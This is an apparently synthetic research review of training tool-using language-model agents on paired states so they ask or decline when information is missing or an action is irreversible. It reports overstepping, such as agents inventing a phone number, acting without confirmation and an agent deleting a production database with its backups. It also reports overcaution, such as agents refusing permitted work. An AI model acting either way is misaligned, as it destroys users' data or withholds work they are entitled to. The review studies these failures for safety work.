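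Yang, Mi and colleagues also tried to correct the errors by training a Qwen3-14B model to rewrite an agent's reasoning just before each action. The training task families were separate from the test families but built around the same distinction. An untrained version of this module raised GPT-5.5's completion of the risky-looking permitted tasks to 46.7%, but lowered its blocking of the disguised harmful actions to 87.6%. Training the module raised completion further, to 57.8%, and restored blocking to 99.5%. However, GPT-5.5's safety score over all four versions fell from 99.4% to 95.5%. The researchers didn't test a module trained on the same number of unrelated examples, so it is unclear whether the matched families mattered.

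### StateAlign's diagnosis and training data

*StateAlign* (Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2026) tests state-contrastive training more directly, by changing the agent itself. It first diagnosed Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 300 pairs of requests. In each pair, one request supplied a value that a tool needed and the other left it out. When the value was there, the model chose the right function 97 to 98% of the time. When it was missing, the model noted this in its reasoning in 95% of responses but asked the user for the value in only 65%.

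In one case, a user wanted to set up two-factor authentication but hadn't given a phone number. The model decided in its reasoning to ask for the number, but then called the tool with "+1234567890". Unlike the text classifiers, which had relied on the wrong feature, this model usually detected the right one but did not act on it.

To train the missing link, Lu and colleagues built about 30,000 situations covering five conditions.

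| Condition | How they made it | Correct next step | Share of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready | Supply all the information and tools | Call the tool | 58.7% |
| Value missing | Delete a value from the user's message | Ask the user | 13.1% |
| Value retrievable | Delete an earlier tool result, or replace an identifier with a description and add a search tool | Look it up | 9.9% |
| No suitable tool | Remove the tool and its substitutes | Say that the task can't be done | 6.5% |
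| Already done | Include a result that completes the request | Reply and stop | 11.8% |

Lu and colleagues started with two public collections of tool-use conversations, ToolMind and LoopTool-23k. A larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, removed faulty examples and wrote most of the edits. For instance, one edit removed "in Lyon" from a request for tomorrow's weather in Lyon for a cycling trip. The editing instructions also required removing any other clues to the missing value, so if a company's stock symbol was missing, the company's name had to be removed too. Where possible, Lu and colleagues linked each edited situation to a "ready" version from the same conversation. 55% of the examples had a linked counterpart that called for a different action.

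Only edits to earlier tool results produce state pairs in the strict sense, and many of these edits change the user's message or the list of tools instead. In three of the four conditions that rule out an immediate call, something the task needs is missing, and in the fourth the work is already done. In the folder example, by contrast, an agent asked to delete *survey_2023* has everything it needs in both states and must decide whether it should go ahead.

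### A reward for outcomes and a contrast for tokens

StateAlign scores each attempt in two ways. For an attempt that should end in a tool call, the outcome reward is:

*R* = γ^(*k*−1) × α × *c* if the attempt succeeds, and 0 otherwise

Success means calling the right function with the right values, and *k* is the step at which this happens. With γ = 0.8, later success scores lower. The factor α is 0.5 if the agent made unnecessary calls and 1 otherwise. The factor *c* is 1 if the agent also handles the next recorded step correctly, or if there is no next step to check, and 0 otherwise.

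When the phone number is missing, an agent that asks for it and then makes the right call succeeds at step 2 and receives a reward of 0.8. If it also makes an unnecessary call, the reward is 0.4. If it invents a number and calls the tool at once, the attempt ends with a reward of 0. When the correct response is to decline or stop, a check of the reply replaces the formula.

The training method, GRPO, has the model make eight attempts from each starting point and favours those that score above the group's average. When all eight get the same reward, there is no basis in the outcome for favouring any of them. A single score for a whole attempt also can't separate good reasoning from bad reasoning within it.

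The second part of the method therefore scores each token, meaning a word or part of a word. Let *h* be the current situation, *h̃* the paired one, *y*ₜ the token at position *t*, and *p* the text before it. The score is:

*r*ₜ = clip(log π₀(*y*ₜ | *h*, *z*, *p*) − log π₀(*y*ₜ | *h̃*, *z̃*, *p*), −1, 1)

Here π₀ is the original model, which stays fixed during training, and "clip" keeps the result between −1 and 1. The reference paths *z* and *z̃* briefly describe the correct steps in each situation.

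In one recorded example, a user asks when an image was created but gives no image ID, while the paired version includes the ID. The model's reasoning reaches "Wait, the user didn't", and the next token is "mention". If π₀ gave that token a probability of 60% without the ID and 30% with it, *r*ₜ would be log 2, or 0.69. A token with the probabilities reversed would score −0.69, and one equally likely in both versions would score 0.

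These scores then weight the training of the current model, π_θ:

*J*_pair = (1/*Z*) Σ *r*ₜ log π_θ(*y*ₜ | *h*, *p*)

*Z* is the number of tokens the model generated. Maximising this sum raises the probability of tokens that fit the current situation and lowers the probability of tokens that fit the paired one. The full objective is *J*_out + 0.1 × *J*_pair, where *J*_out is the GRPO objective for the outcome reward.

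Unlike preference training, this method compares one answer across two situations, but the reference paths complicate the interpretation. In the image example, the path for the first situation already contains a request for the ID, which would make "didn't mention" more likely even if π₀ paid little attention to the situation. Lu and colleagues report no version of the method without the paths, so it's unclear how much of the contrast comes from the difference between the situations.

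### Gains on tool-use tests

Lu and colleagues trained five models with 4 to 14 billion parameters and tested them on BFCL, a benchmark of multi-turn function calling; ToolSandbox, which measures progress through longer tasks; and When2Call, where the model must decide whether to call a tool, ask a question or decline. They also measured tool hallucination, which is calling or making up a tool when no tool is available or the only one is irrelevant. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B.

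| Training | BFCL | ToolSandbox | When2Call | Hallucination, no tool | Hallucination, irrelevant tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 45.5 | 73.4 | 66.4 | 59.8 | 28.2 |
| LoopTool | 53.1 | 76.9 | 68.8 | 64.3 | 28.4 |
| New states, simple reward | 51.9 | 78.2 | 71.7 | 55.6 | 26.6 |
| New states, outcome reward only | 53.0 | 76.2 | 71.0 | 62.2 | 30.3 |
| StateAlign in full | 55.2 | 79.3 | 72.4 | 56.1 | 25.0 |

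*All scores run from 0 to 100. Lower is better in the last two columns.*

The full method raised the BFCL score from 45.5 to 55.2. The other four models gained between 4.4 and 18.1 points. On the diagnostic pairs with a missing value, Qwen3-8B got both members right 76.9% of the time, up from 63.5%. This measure is the counterpart of contrast consistency. When the value was present, the model chose the right function 97.1% of the time after training, compared with 97.7% before. On these pairs, it learned to ask more often without becoming noticeably overcautious.

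However, LoopTool, an existing version of Qwen3-8B trained on LoopTool-23k, scored 75.4% on the same pairs. In that dataset, 87.1% of the examples are direct calls, only 1.3% require a question to the user, and none has a linked counterpart. Ordinary tool-use training thus produced a gain of 11.9 points, compared with StateAlign's 13.4. LoopTool's score may be inflated, because its training data was one of the two sources from which Lu and colleagues built their pairs, and it may have been trained on some of the original conversations. They excluded those conversations from StateAlign's training.

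### How much the pairs contributed

In the text experiments, the apparent benefit of edited pairs often shrank when they were compared with an equal amount of ordinary data. Lu and colleagues compare their new states with the original data, using the same kind of reward for both. With the reward from an earlier method, ToolRL, the BFCL score was 48.9 after training on the original data and 53.0 after training on the new states. With a simple reward of one or zero for a single step, the scores were 47.2 and 51.9. Neither comparison used the token contrast.

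But the baselines were not matched for size. The original data for ToolRL has 4,000 examples, about an eighth as many as the new set, and its model trained for 200 steps instead of 400. For the simple reward, the original data was ToolMind, and Lu and colleagues do not report matching its size to the new set's. Quality also differed, because Qwen3.8-27B had filtered the new examples.

The mix of situations probably matters more than the size of the dataset. In the ToolRL data, 86.9% of the examples are direct calls, compared with 58.7% of the new states. A model that rarely trains on cases where it should ask or decline will do worse on tests of asking and declining. A fair baseline would have the same number of examples in each of the five conditions, taken from unrelated conversations. Without that baseline, the gains show that practice with all five conditions helps, but not that pairing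 them does.

The evidence on the token contrast is also mixed. Adding it to the outcome reward cut Qwen3-8B's no-tool hallucination rate from 62.2% to 56.1%, but the rate before training was 59.8%, so the outcome reward alone had made the model worse. The simple reward, applied to the same states without any contrast, reached 55.6%, which differs from the full method by only one or two of the 296 test cases. On this measure, the contrast seems to have offset the harm done by the more elaborate outcome reward.

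StateAlign did better than the simple reward on the other four measures, by 3.3 points on BFCL and by 0.7 to 1.6 points on the rest. StateAlign both changes the outcome reward and adds the contrast, so this comparison doesn't show which change produced the gains. Comparing StateAlign with the outcome reward alone better isolates the effect of the contrast.

| Model | BFCL, outcome reward only | BFCL, full method | No-tool hallucination, original model | Outcome reward only | Full method |
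|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 46.9 | 48.3 | 49.9 | 54.7 | 44.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.0 | 55.2 | 59.8 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.3 | 54.8 | 53.9 | 56.9 | 45.0 |

The contrast reduced hallucination by 6 to 12 points at all three model sizes, and at 4B and 14B it brought the rate well below the original model's. Lu and colleagues do not report the simple reward at those two sizes, so nobody knows whether it would have done as well there. The BFCL gains of 0.5 to 2.2 points are about as large as the variation between repeated evaluations of the same trained model. There is no estimate of how much results vary between training runs.

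Even this comparison isn't perfectly controlled. The full method reserves a fifth of each batch for paired situations in which every attempt succeeded, so it trains on a somewhat different selection of states. The comparison also lacks a control run with randomly matched pairs, which Teney and colleagues included in their experiments.

The best evidence for the contrast comes from another 300 pairs, in which the agent must look up a value in one situation and can act immediately in the other. The model trained with only the outcome reward got both right in 80.2% of pairs, and the full method raised this to 85.8%. But these pairs came from the training pool, so they can't show that the improvement carries over to new cases.

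Lu and colleagues did not hold out any of the five conditions from training. Their benchmarks contain new tasks from other sources, and a search found no questions shared between the training data and BFCL's multi-turn tests or When2Call. In that respect the tests resemble the Amazon and Yelp reviews, which nobody had edited. But BFCL has categories for missing values and missing functions, and When2Call tests the choice between calling, asking and declining, so the agent has already trained on the conditions it meets in these new tasks. In Joshi and He's experiments, training on insertions lowered accuracy on negations. The equivalent experiment here would be to train on four conditions and test on the fifth.

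Recovery from tool errors is the closest thing to an untrained condition. In one BFCL task, a car's engine won't start because the doors are unlocked. The original model reported this and asked whether to lock them. The StateAlign model locked the doors, tried again, found that the brake pedal had to be pressed, pressed it and started the engine. After errors caused by an unmet precondition, success rose from 80.5% to 92.3%. LoopTool reached 89.9%, so most of that improvement didn't require state pairs either.

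### Reversibility and stakes

Nobody seems to have published a study that trains language-model agents on pairs of states that differ in reversibility or stakes. Several related studies either test agents on such differences or train them on another kind of pair.

In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) edited recorded agent tasks along six dimensions, including how reversible an action is, how many people it affects and whether anyone can review it first. They also built matched scenarios in which the agent either could or could not do the task safely. The leading models acted unsafely in 5 to 7% of the scenarios with a safe way to do the task, and in 27 to 40% of those without one. When the researchers removed the review step, models acted unsafely in 45 of 86 cases they had previously handled safely. Open models tuned for safety made the opposite mistake, refusing more often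 than other open models even when a safe way existed. The researchers tested 20 models but did not train any of them on the edited scenarios.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, use a guard outside the model to classify each tool call by whether it can be undone, taking its arguments into account, and to ask for approval where necessary. The guard intervened in all 29 recorded runs in which an attack led to a harmful action, compared with 18 for a rule that only separates reading from writing. On 1,209 harmless runs, the guard added nine requests for approval. In experiments with files and databases, they also found that recovery depends on what someone saved beforehand and what changed afterwards, as in the folder example.

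*REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) contains pairs that differ only in reversibility, but for simulated robots and moving points. In one pair, a drain pulls the agent in. The agent can't overcome the force in one version, but in the other the force is 0.8 and the agent's maximum is 1.0, so it can escape. The layout, rewards and penalties are the same in both. The pairs are designed to measure how much irreversibility harms learning, and they don't teach an agent to choose different actions in the two versions.

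Other studies train on pairs of actions. *SafeBranch* (2026) uses 475 pairs, each with one safe and one unsafe action, to train embodied agents, which act in a physical or simulated world. Both actions in a pair follow the same history, so the pair shows which action is better in one state but doesn't include a second state in which the other action would be right.

Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, trained small models in a simulated office where every tool is labelled with its effect. Deleting an event or sending an email counts as irreversible, and the agent must get the user's confirmation first. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B made 94 such calls without confirmation in 498 office tasks. Training it to imitate correct examples eliminated them. In an online shop with unfamiliar tools, however, the two main fine-tuned versions made more unconfirmed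 purchases, cancellations or refunds (24 and 37) than the original model, which made 7 in 547 tasks.

The models had apparently learned to ask for confirmation when they saw the names of the office tools. Nothing in the training discouraged this, because each tool's label stays the same whatever the state. Deleting is always labelled irreversible in this office, whether or not a copy exists, so an agent that recognises the word "delete" never needs to check. When Kovalenko and Redchych put the effects into the tool descriptions and varied the tools' names in training, unconfirmed calls in the shop fell only from 24 to 19, which may be due to chance.

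They also trained on about 7,600 pairs of a good and a bad next step, including pairs in which the bad step was an irreversible action without confirmation. They tried three objectives on the full set, and none did better in the shop or on a harder set of office tasks than the same amount of further training on good examples alone. One of the three, a standard form of preference training, reduced unconfirmed calls in the shop from 24 to 5, but the success rate fell from 83.7% to 67.1%.

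Training on refusals had a stronger side effect. Kovalenko and Redchych replaced a tenth of the office tasks with ones that lacked the necessary tool, so the agent had to decline. After this training, another small model, Falcon3-3B, almost stopped using tools in the unfamiliar shop. Its calls per task fell from 6.20 to 0.01, and its success rate fell from 35.4% to 17.4%.

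## Which lessons carry over from text edits to state edits

Nobody has trained agents on state pairs that differ in reversibility, so the text experiments are the best guide to how such training would go. Their lessons about running a fair comparison should hold for agents too, but other lessons depend on properties of text that environments don't share. Most of what follows is inference, because the agent studies have tested only parts of it.

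### A fair baseline

The lesson most likely to carry over is to compare training on state pairs with training on an equal number of unpaired tasks, because this comparison isn't specific to text. Practice with tools tends to improve an agent whether or not the tasks are paired, as LoopTool's gain on the StateAlign diagnostic pairs suggests.

For agents, the baseline of unpaired tasks should match the paired set in size and, unlike StateAlign's baselines, in its mix of correct actions. The unpaired tasks should also cover the same state factors, with each task coming from a different situation.

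The harness, the software that runs the model and carries out its tool calls, also has to stay the same. When Yang, Mi and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex, it completed 28.1% of the permitted tasks that look risky. In OpenClaw, which pushes the model to keep acting until the task is done, it completed 36.6%. This 8.5-point difference is several times the gain from StateAlign's token contrast on BFCL.

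### Six state factors, with one held out

Joshi and He's model trained on insertions did worse on negations, and using more edit types with the same number of examples improved its results on MNLI. By analogy, an agent trained only on pairs about backups might learn to look for a backup and ignore everything else that can make a deletion permanent, so six factors seem worth varying.

| State factor | The agent can go ahead | The agent should ask first |
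|---|---|---|
| Backup | A verified backup of the folder exists | No backup exists |
| Sole copy | The backup is on another disk | The backup is inside the folder itself |
| Retention period | The user is away for 14 days, and backups last 27 days | The user is away for 14 days, and backups last 6 days |
| Other users | Nobody else uses the folder | A colleague is still adding files to it |
| Right to restore | The user can restore the backup | Only an outside company can restore it |
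| Message already sent | The email with the wrong price is still a draft | The client has received the email |

In the last row, the instruction is to correct the price. The agent can edit the email if it is still a draft, but if the client already has it, the agent should ask before sending a correction. The retention periods come from *Backups*, in the documentation of Railway, a cloud hosting company that keeps daily backups for 6 days and weekly backups for 27 days.

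An incident on Railway's servers in April 2026 shows why one factor isn't enough. A coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the main database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, and all its backups in nine seconds. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports a 30-hour outage. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, the backups were on the same storage volume as the live data.

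Railway also had a 48-hour recovery window. In *Postgress volume lost*, a support thread about another deletion that month, a Railway employee explains that the window applied only to deletions through the web dashboard. Deletions through the API were immediate and permanent. Yet Tom's Hardware reports that Railway later recovered PocketOS's data, apparently in full. An agent that checked only whether a backup existed would have found that one did and still caused the outage.

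To find out whether training carries over to new kinds of facts, a developer has to leave one factor out of training entirely and test on it. Backup, sole copy and retention period all concern whether a copy survives, so training on two of them partly prepares an agent for the third. "Message already sent" has less in common with the others and is a harder test. Holding out each factor in turn would show how much the result depends on which one is left out.

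### Changes that should not matter

An agent trained only on pairs with different correct actions might learn to ask whenever it sees an unusual detail. Sen and colleagues' classifiers made a similar mistake when they flagged harmless posts that mentioned women. The remedy is to add pairs that differ in surface details but have the same correct action. For example, a developer could rename the folder *survey_2023* to *FINAL_DO_NOT_LOSE* and keep the verified backup. The agent should delete the folder under either name.

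Surface changes should concentrate on alarming names and wording rather than random clutter, because alarming language has a larger effect. When Lu and colleagues removed irrelevant history from 300 pairs of conversations, the four versions of Qwen3-8B they tested chose the same type of action in 92.6 to 96.2% of comparisons. In 16 of the 17 configurations that Yang, Mi and colleagues tested, the most common failure within a matched family was to block the forbidden action correctly but fail the permitted task that looks risky.

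The same idea can be used to check the labels. In *LatentRiskBench*, Cong, He and colleagues (2026) built pairs of office workflows that end in the same action. For instance, sending a marketing draft to an outside platform breaks company policy only if earlier steps added internal pricing information to it. If rewording or reordering the earlier steps changed the label while the relevant state stayed the same, they did not count the case as state-dependent.

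### Traces of the editing

Cong and colleagues also compared two automatic checkers on 100 violations. The checker given only the final action detected 9%, while the one also given the history and surrounding records detected 96%. The first figure is low partly by design, because both workflows in a pair end with the same action. A stricter check for training data would give a classifier everything except the decisive fact. If the classifier still predicts the correct action more than half the time on balanced pairs, something other than that fact indicates the answer.

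Such clues are likely when every edit goes in the same direction. Cong and colleagues edited rule-following workflows to create violations, so every edited workflow is a violation. That may do little harm when testing models that have never seen the pairs, but a model trained on them could learn to recognise the editing instead of the risk, just as BERT could learn to recognise edited film reviews.

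For state pairs, a developer can remove a backup in half of the edits and add one in the other half, or generate both states from a template so that neither is the original. Pairs with only surface changes also help, because those edits don't change the correct action.

### Labels from execution

The analogy is weaker for labels. In the text experiments, a person had to judge whether an edit changed the correct answer. In an environment that a program can reset, the developer can take the action, try to undo it and look at the result.

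In *Davinci-Tool*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used resets to create training pairs. At chosen points in a task, they restored the same state, let the model try several decisions, and used programs to check the outcomes. Fine-tuning on successful examples had already raised a 30-billion-parameter model from 52.4 to 85.1 on τ²-bench, a test of customer-service tasks. Training it to prefer the decisions with better outcomes then raised the score to 88.2.

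These pairs, like SafeBranch's, contrast two actions in one state. Once the environment exists, however, adding a second state may require little more than a different starting snapshot, so it could cost much less than 0.6 times the cost of a new task, the ratio at which edited yes/no questions became worthwhile. Building the environments is a separate cost, which is large if each covers only a few tasks. Yuan and colleagues built and audited 191 simulated domains.

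Waghmare and Sufi's recovery experiments show what labels from execution could look like. They made a change, sometimes followed it with someone else's change, and then tried to undo the first one.

| Action | Situation | Attempt to undo it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a file | Nobody has edited it since | Restore a saved copy | The original returns |
| Edit a file | A colleague has edited another paragraph | Restore a saved copy | The colleague's work is lost |
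| Edit a file | A colleague has edited another paragraph | Merge the versions | Only the agent's edit disappears |
| Edit a file | A colleague has edited the same line | Merge the versions | The program stops and leaves the file alone |
| Create a database table | Somebody has added a row to it | Delete the table | The new row is lost |
| Change a database row | Nobody saved the old value | Roll back | Nothing happens, because the change is already final |
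| Change a database row | The old value is saved and the row is otherwise unchanged | Write the old value back | The old value returns |
| Close a tab with an unsaved plain-text draft | The browser is Chromium or Firefox | Reopen the tab | The draft returns |
| Close a tab with an unsaved plain-text draft | The browser is Safari | Reopen the tab | The draft is lost |

Each result held for every text they tried, four for the files and two for the rest. They chose the cases to test particular claims about undoing, so the table shows what can happen but not how often. Several pairs of rows could become state pairs with little change.

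Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for restoring a state exactly. Somebody must have saved the earlier state in full, the agent or its user must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the changed state. These conditions and the loss of colleagues' work together cover most of the six state factors.

The deleted table shows how automatic labels can be wrong. After the deletion, the database looks exactly as it did before the agent acted, so a program that compares only those two states would label the recovery perfect. To label it correctly, the program must also check that other people's later work has survived.

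Labels based on judgement can be inconsistent. A reviewer working with AI suggestions rated how reversible 148 tools were, and only 75 ratings matched Waghmare and Sufi's draft list. Some of the differences came from assumptions about who would see a change or who would carry out the recovery. A state pair has to specify those facts, which should make agreement easier.

Execution can show whether a deletion is recoverable, but not whether the user would have wanted to be asked. Checking the final state can also miss over-caution. If an agent asks before deleting a folder with a verified backup and gets permission, the files end up the same as if it had deleted the folder without asking. *EnvFactory* (2026) faced a related problem, since several sequences of tool calls can be correct. Its reward combines a check of the final database state, a comparison to a reference sequence and a penalty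 for length.

### Facts the agent has not read

A text classifier receives the whole edited sentence, while an agent may have to call a tool to find the fact that differs. Zhai and colleagues distinguish what an agent knows from the state of the world. In a state pair, the world differs between the two tasks, but the agent starts with the same knowledge in both and can't tell them apart until it looks. Any difference in its actions before then is due to chance, and the correct first step in both tasks is to look up the relevant fact.

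An agent can therefore fail a pair because it never looked or because it ignored what it found. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) separated these failures in *From Evidence to Action*, using 131 tasks that each required one consequential action, such as a refund. They tested five models, each in two harnesses. In 37.0 to 66.9% of the runs where an agent acted, it acted before it had all the required evidence. Agents that waited for the evidence got the action right at least 93.2% of the time in nine of the ten configurations.

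However, an agent can check the state and still act when it should not. In 43 of these tasks, Lin and colleagues made a decisive record unavailable, so the agent should not have acted. Three agents still acted in 66 of the 129 runs, and in 65 of those they had called the tool that should have returned the record. When the researchers gave the agents the tool's responses directly, the number of runs with an action fell only to 45. A test on state pairs should therefore record both whether the agent read the decisive fact and what it did next.

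Writing the whole state into the prompt would make state pairs easier to produce but leave out most of this difficulty. Lin and colleagues turned the same single-action tasks into questions about whether a given action was right. Three configurations answered at least 95% of the questions correctly but completed at most 52% of the tasks correctly when they had to investigate and act.

### One change and many observations

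When an editor changes "eating" to "drinking", the rest of the sentence stays the same, but removing a backup changes the list of backups, the free disk space, the nightly log and the result of any attempt to restore a file. If a developer edits only the list, the agent may find a log entry for a backup that the list doesn't contain. A simulated environment can avoid such contradictions by computing every observation from one underlying state.

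State edits could have an advantage over text edits because a simulator changes everything that follows from the missing backup, including signs of it that a human editor might overlook. In Joshi and He's linear model, edits did harm when they left too many of the features that determine the label unchanged.

But the simulator also changes details that shouldn't affect the agent's decision. If backups are on the same disk as the folder, every state with a backup has less free space than its partner. An agent could learn to delete whenever the disk is nearly full, which would fail on any system that keeps its backups elsewhere. Pairing doesn't remove this clue, because it changes along with the correct action, as "no" did in the inference edits. The developer has to remove the correlation separately, for example by varying the number of unrelated files on the disk.

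The two runs also stop being minimally different once the agent acts. In one run the folder is gone, and in the other the agent is reading the user's reply. Lu and colleagues applied their token contrast only to the part of each attempt before the recorded continuation and trained the continuation on its outcome alone. State pairs in longer tasks will probably need a similar limit.

### When asking is worth the interruption

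Most of the text experiments counted a false positive and a false negative as equally bad. For an agent, one error may be a needless question and the other the loss of a week's work. Suppose a question costs the user 2 minutes and an unrecoverable deletion costs 40 hours, or 2,400 minutes. If *p* is the probability that no backup exists, deleting without asking costs 2,400*p* minutes on average. Asking is cheaper when:

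2,400*p* > 2, or *p* > 1/1,200 ≈ 0.08%

The agent should therefore ask unless it is more than 99.9% sure that a backup exists. This threshold depends heavily on how much harm waiting does. If a question holds up an overnight job for eight hours, asking is worthwhile only when *p*, the probability that there is no backup, is above about 20%.

The agent can often look for a backup instead. Suppose a lookup takes 6 seconds (0.1 minutes) and 5% of folders have no backup.

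| What the agent does | Average cost per folder |
|---|---|
| Deletes without checking | 120 minutes |
| Always asks | 2 minutes |
| Looks, and asks if there is no backup | 0.2 minutes |
| The same, but the lookup misses 1% of missing backups | 1.4 minutes |
| The same, but the lookup misses 5% of missing backups | 6.2 minutes |

A perfect lookup is ten times cheaper than always asking. But if the lookup wrongly reports a usable backup for more than about 1.5% of the folders without one, always asking is cheaper. The PocketOS backups, which disappeared with the live data, would have caused this kind of error.

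*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) studies the same trade-off between the effort of checking and the risk of acting on outdated information. One baseline that verified everything before acting completed 74.6% of tasks but still had a raw harm rate of 28.0%, so more checking doesn't guarantee safety.

Contrast consistency doesn't measure how much time each type of error loses. In the earlier example of 100 state pairs, the agent with 80% consistency destroys 20 irreplaceable folders, losing 800 hours. The agent that always asks scores zero, but its 100 needless questions take only 3 hours and 20 minutes. Consistency measures whether the agent responds to the fact, so estimating the time lost requires a separate count of each type of error.

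Refusals also need their own count. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) addresses agents that refuse even though they have permission to act and evidence that the action is safe, and notes that some scoring methods give such an agent the same zero as one that crashed.

Balanced pairs can also teach the wrong base rate. Half of the states in the training data have no backup, while on a well-run system the share might be one in 10,000. This matters only when the agent can't read the backup record. An agent that has learned to expect a missing backup half the time will then ask, even when the real risk is below the 0.08% threshold.

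### A design with 2,400 tasks

An experiment with three training sets of equal size could separate the effect of pairing from the effect of variety.

| Training set | Contents | Tasks | Separate situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor | 1,200 pairs on backups | 2,400 | 1,200 |
| Five factors | 240 pairs on each of five factors | 2,400 | 1,200 |
| Unpaired | 480 tasks on each of the same five factors | 2,400 | 2,400 |

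In each set, the agent should go ahead in half of the tasks and ask in the other half. The model, the harness and the number of training steps are the same throughout. The test uses pairs that differ in the sixth factor, such as whether a message has already been sent, and pairs that differ only in surface details. The main score is contrast consistency, and the researchers also count harmful actions and needless questions.

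Comparing the five-factor set with the unpaired set shows the effect of pairing, and comparing it with the one-factor set shows the effect of variety. The one-factor and unpaired sets differ in both pairing and variety, so a gap between them would be hard to interpret on its own.

| Result on the sixth factor | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Five factors does best | Pairing and variety both help |
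| Five factors and unpaired tie, ahead of one factor | Variety helps, but pairing adds nothing at equal size |
| One factor and five factors tie, ahead of unpaired | Pairing helps, and the agent learns to look for decisive facts even from one factor |
| Unpaired does best | Separate situations are worth more than contrasts between similar ones |
| All three tie with the untrained model | Nothing the agent learned carries over to the new factor |

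The last result would require testing the trained agents on new pairs about backups, a factor in all three training sets. If they do well, they have learned about backups but not about irreversible actions in general. If they fail there too, the training didn't work, and the experiment can't show whether pairing would help.

If the five-factor and unpaired sets tie, pairs could still be the better choice because they may cost less. If a second state costs a tenth as much as a new task, the 2,400 paired tasks (1,200 new tasks, each with a second state) cost the same as 1,320 unpaired ones.

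The test set has to be large because the differences between models may be small. With 300 test pairs and consistency near 50%, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two models is about 8 points if their mistakes are unrelated. With 1,000 pairs, it is about 4.4 points, still larger than many of the gains in the text experiments. Variation between training runs adds to this uncertainty, so each training set needs several runs.

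Holding out each factor in turn would take 18 training sets: six with one factor, six with five factors and six unpaired. With three runs per set, the experiment would need 54 training runs. The researchers can test each model trained on one factor on the other five, which would show whether backups are an unusually good or bad factor to train on.
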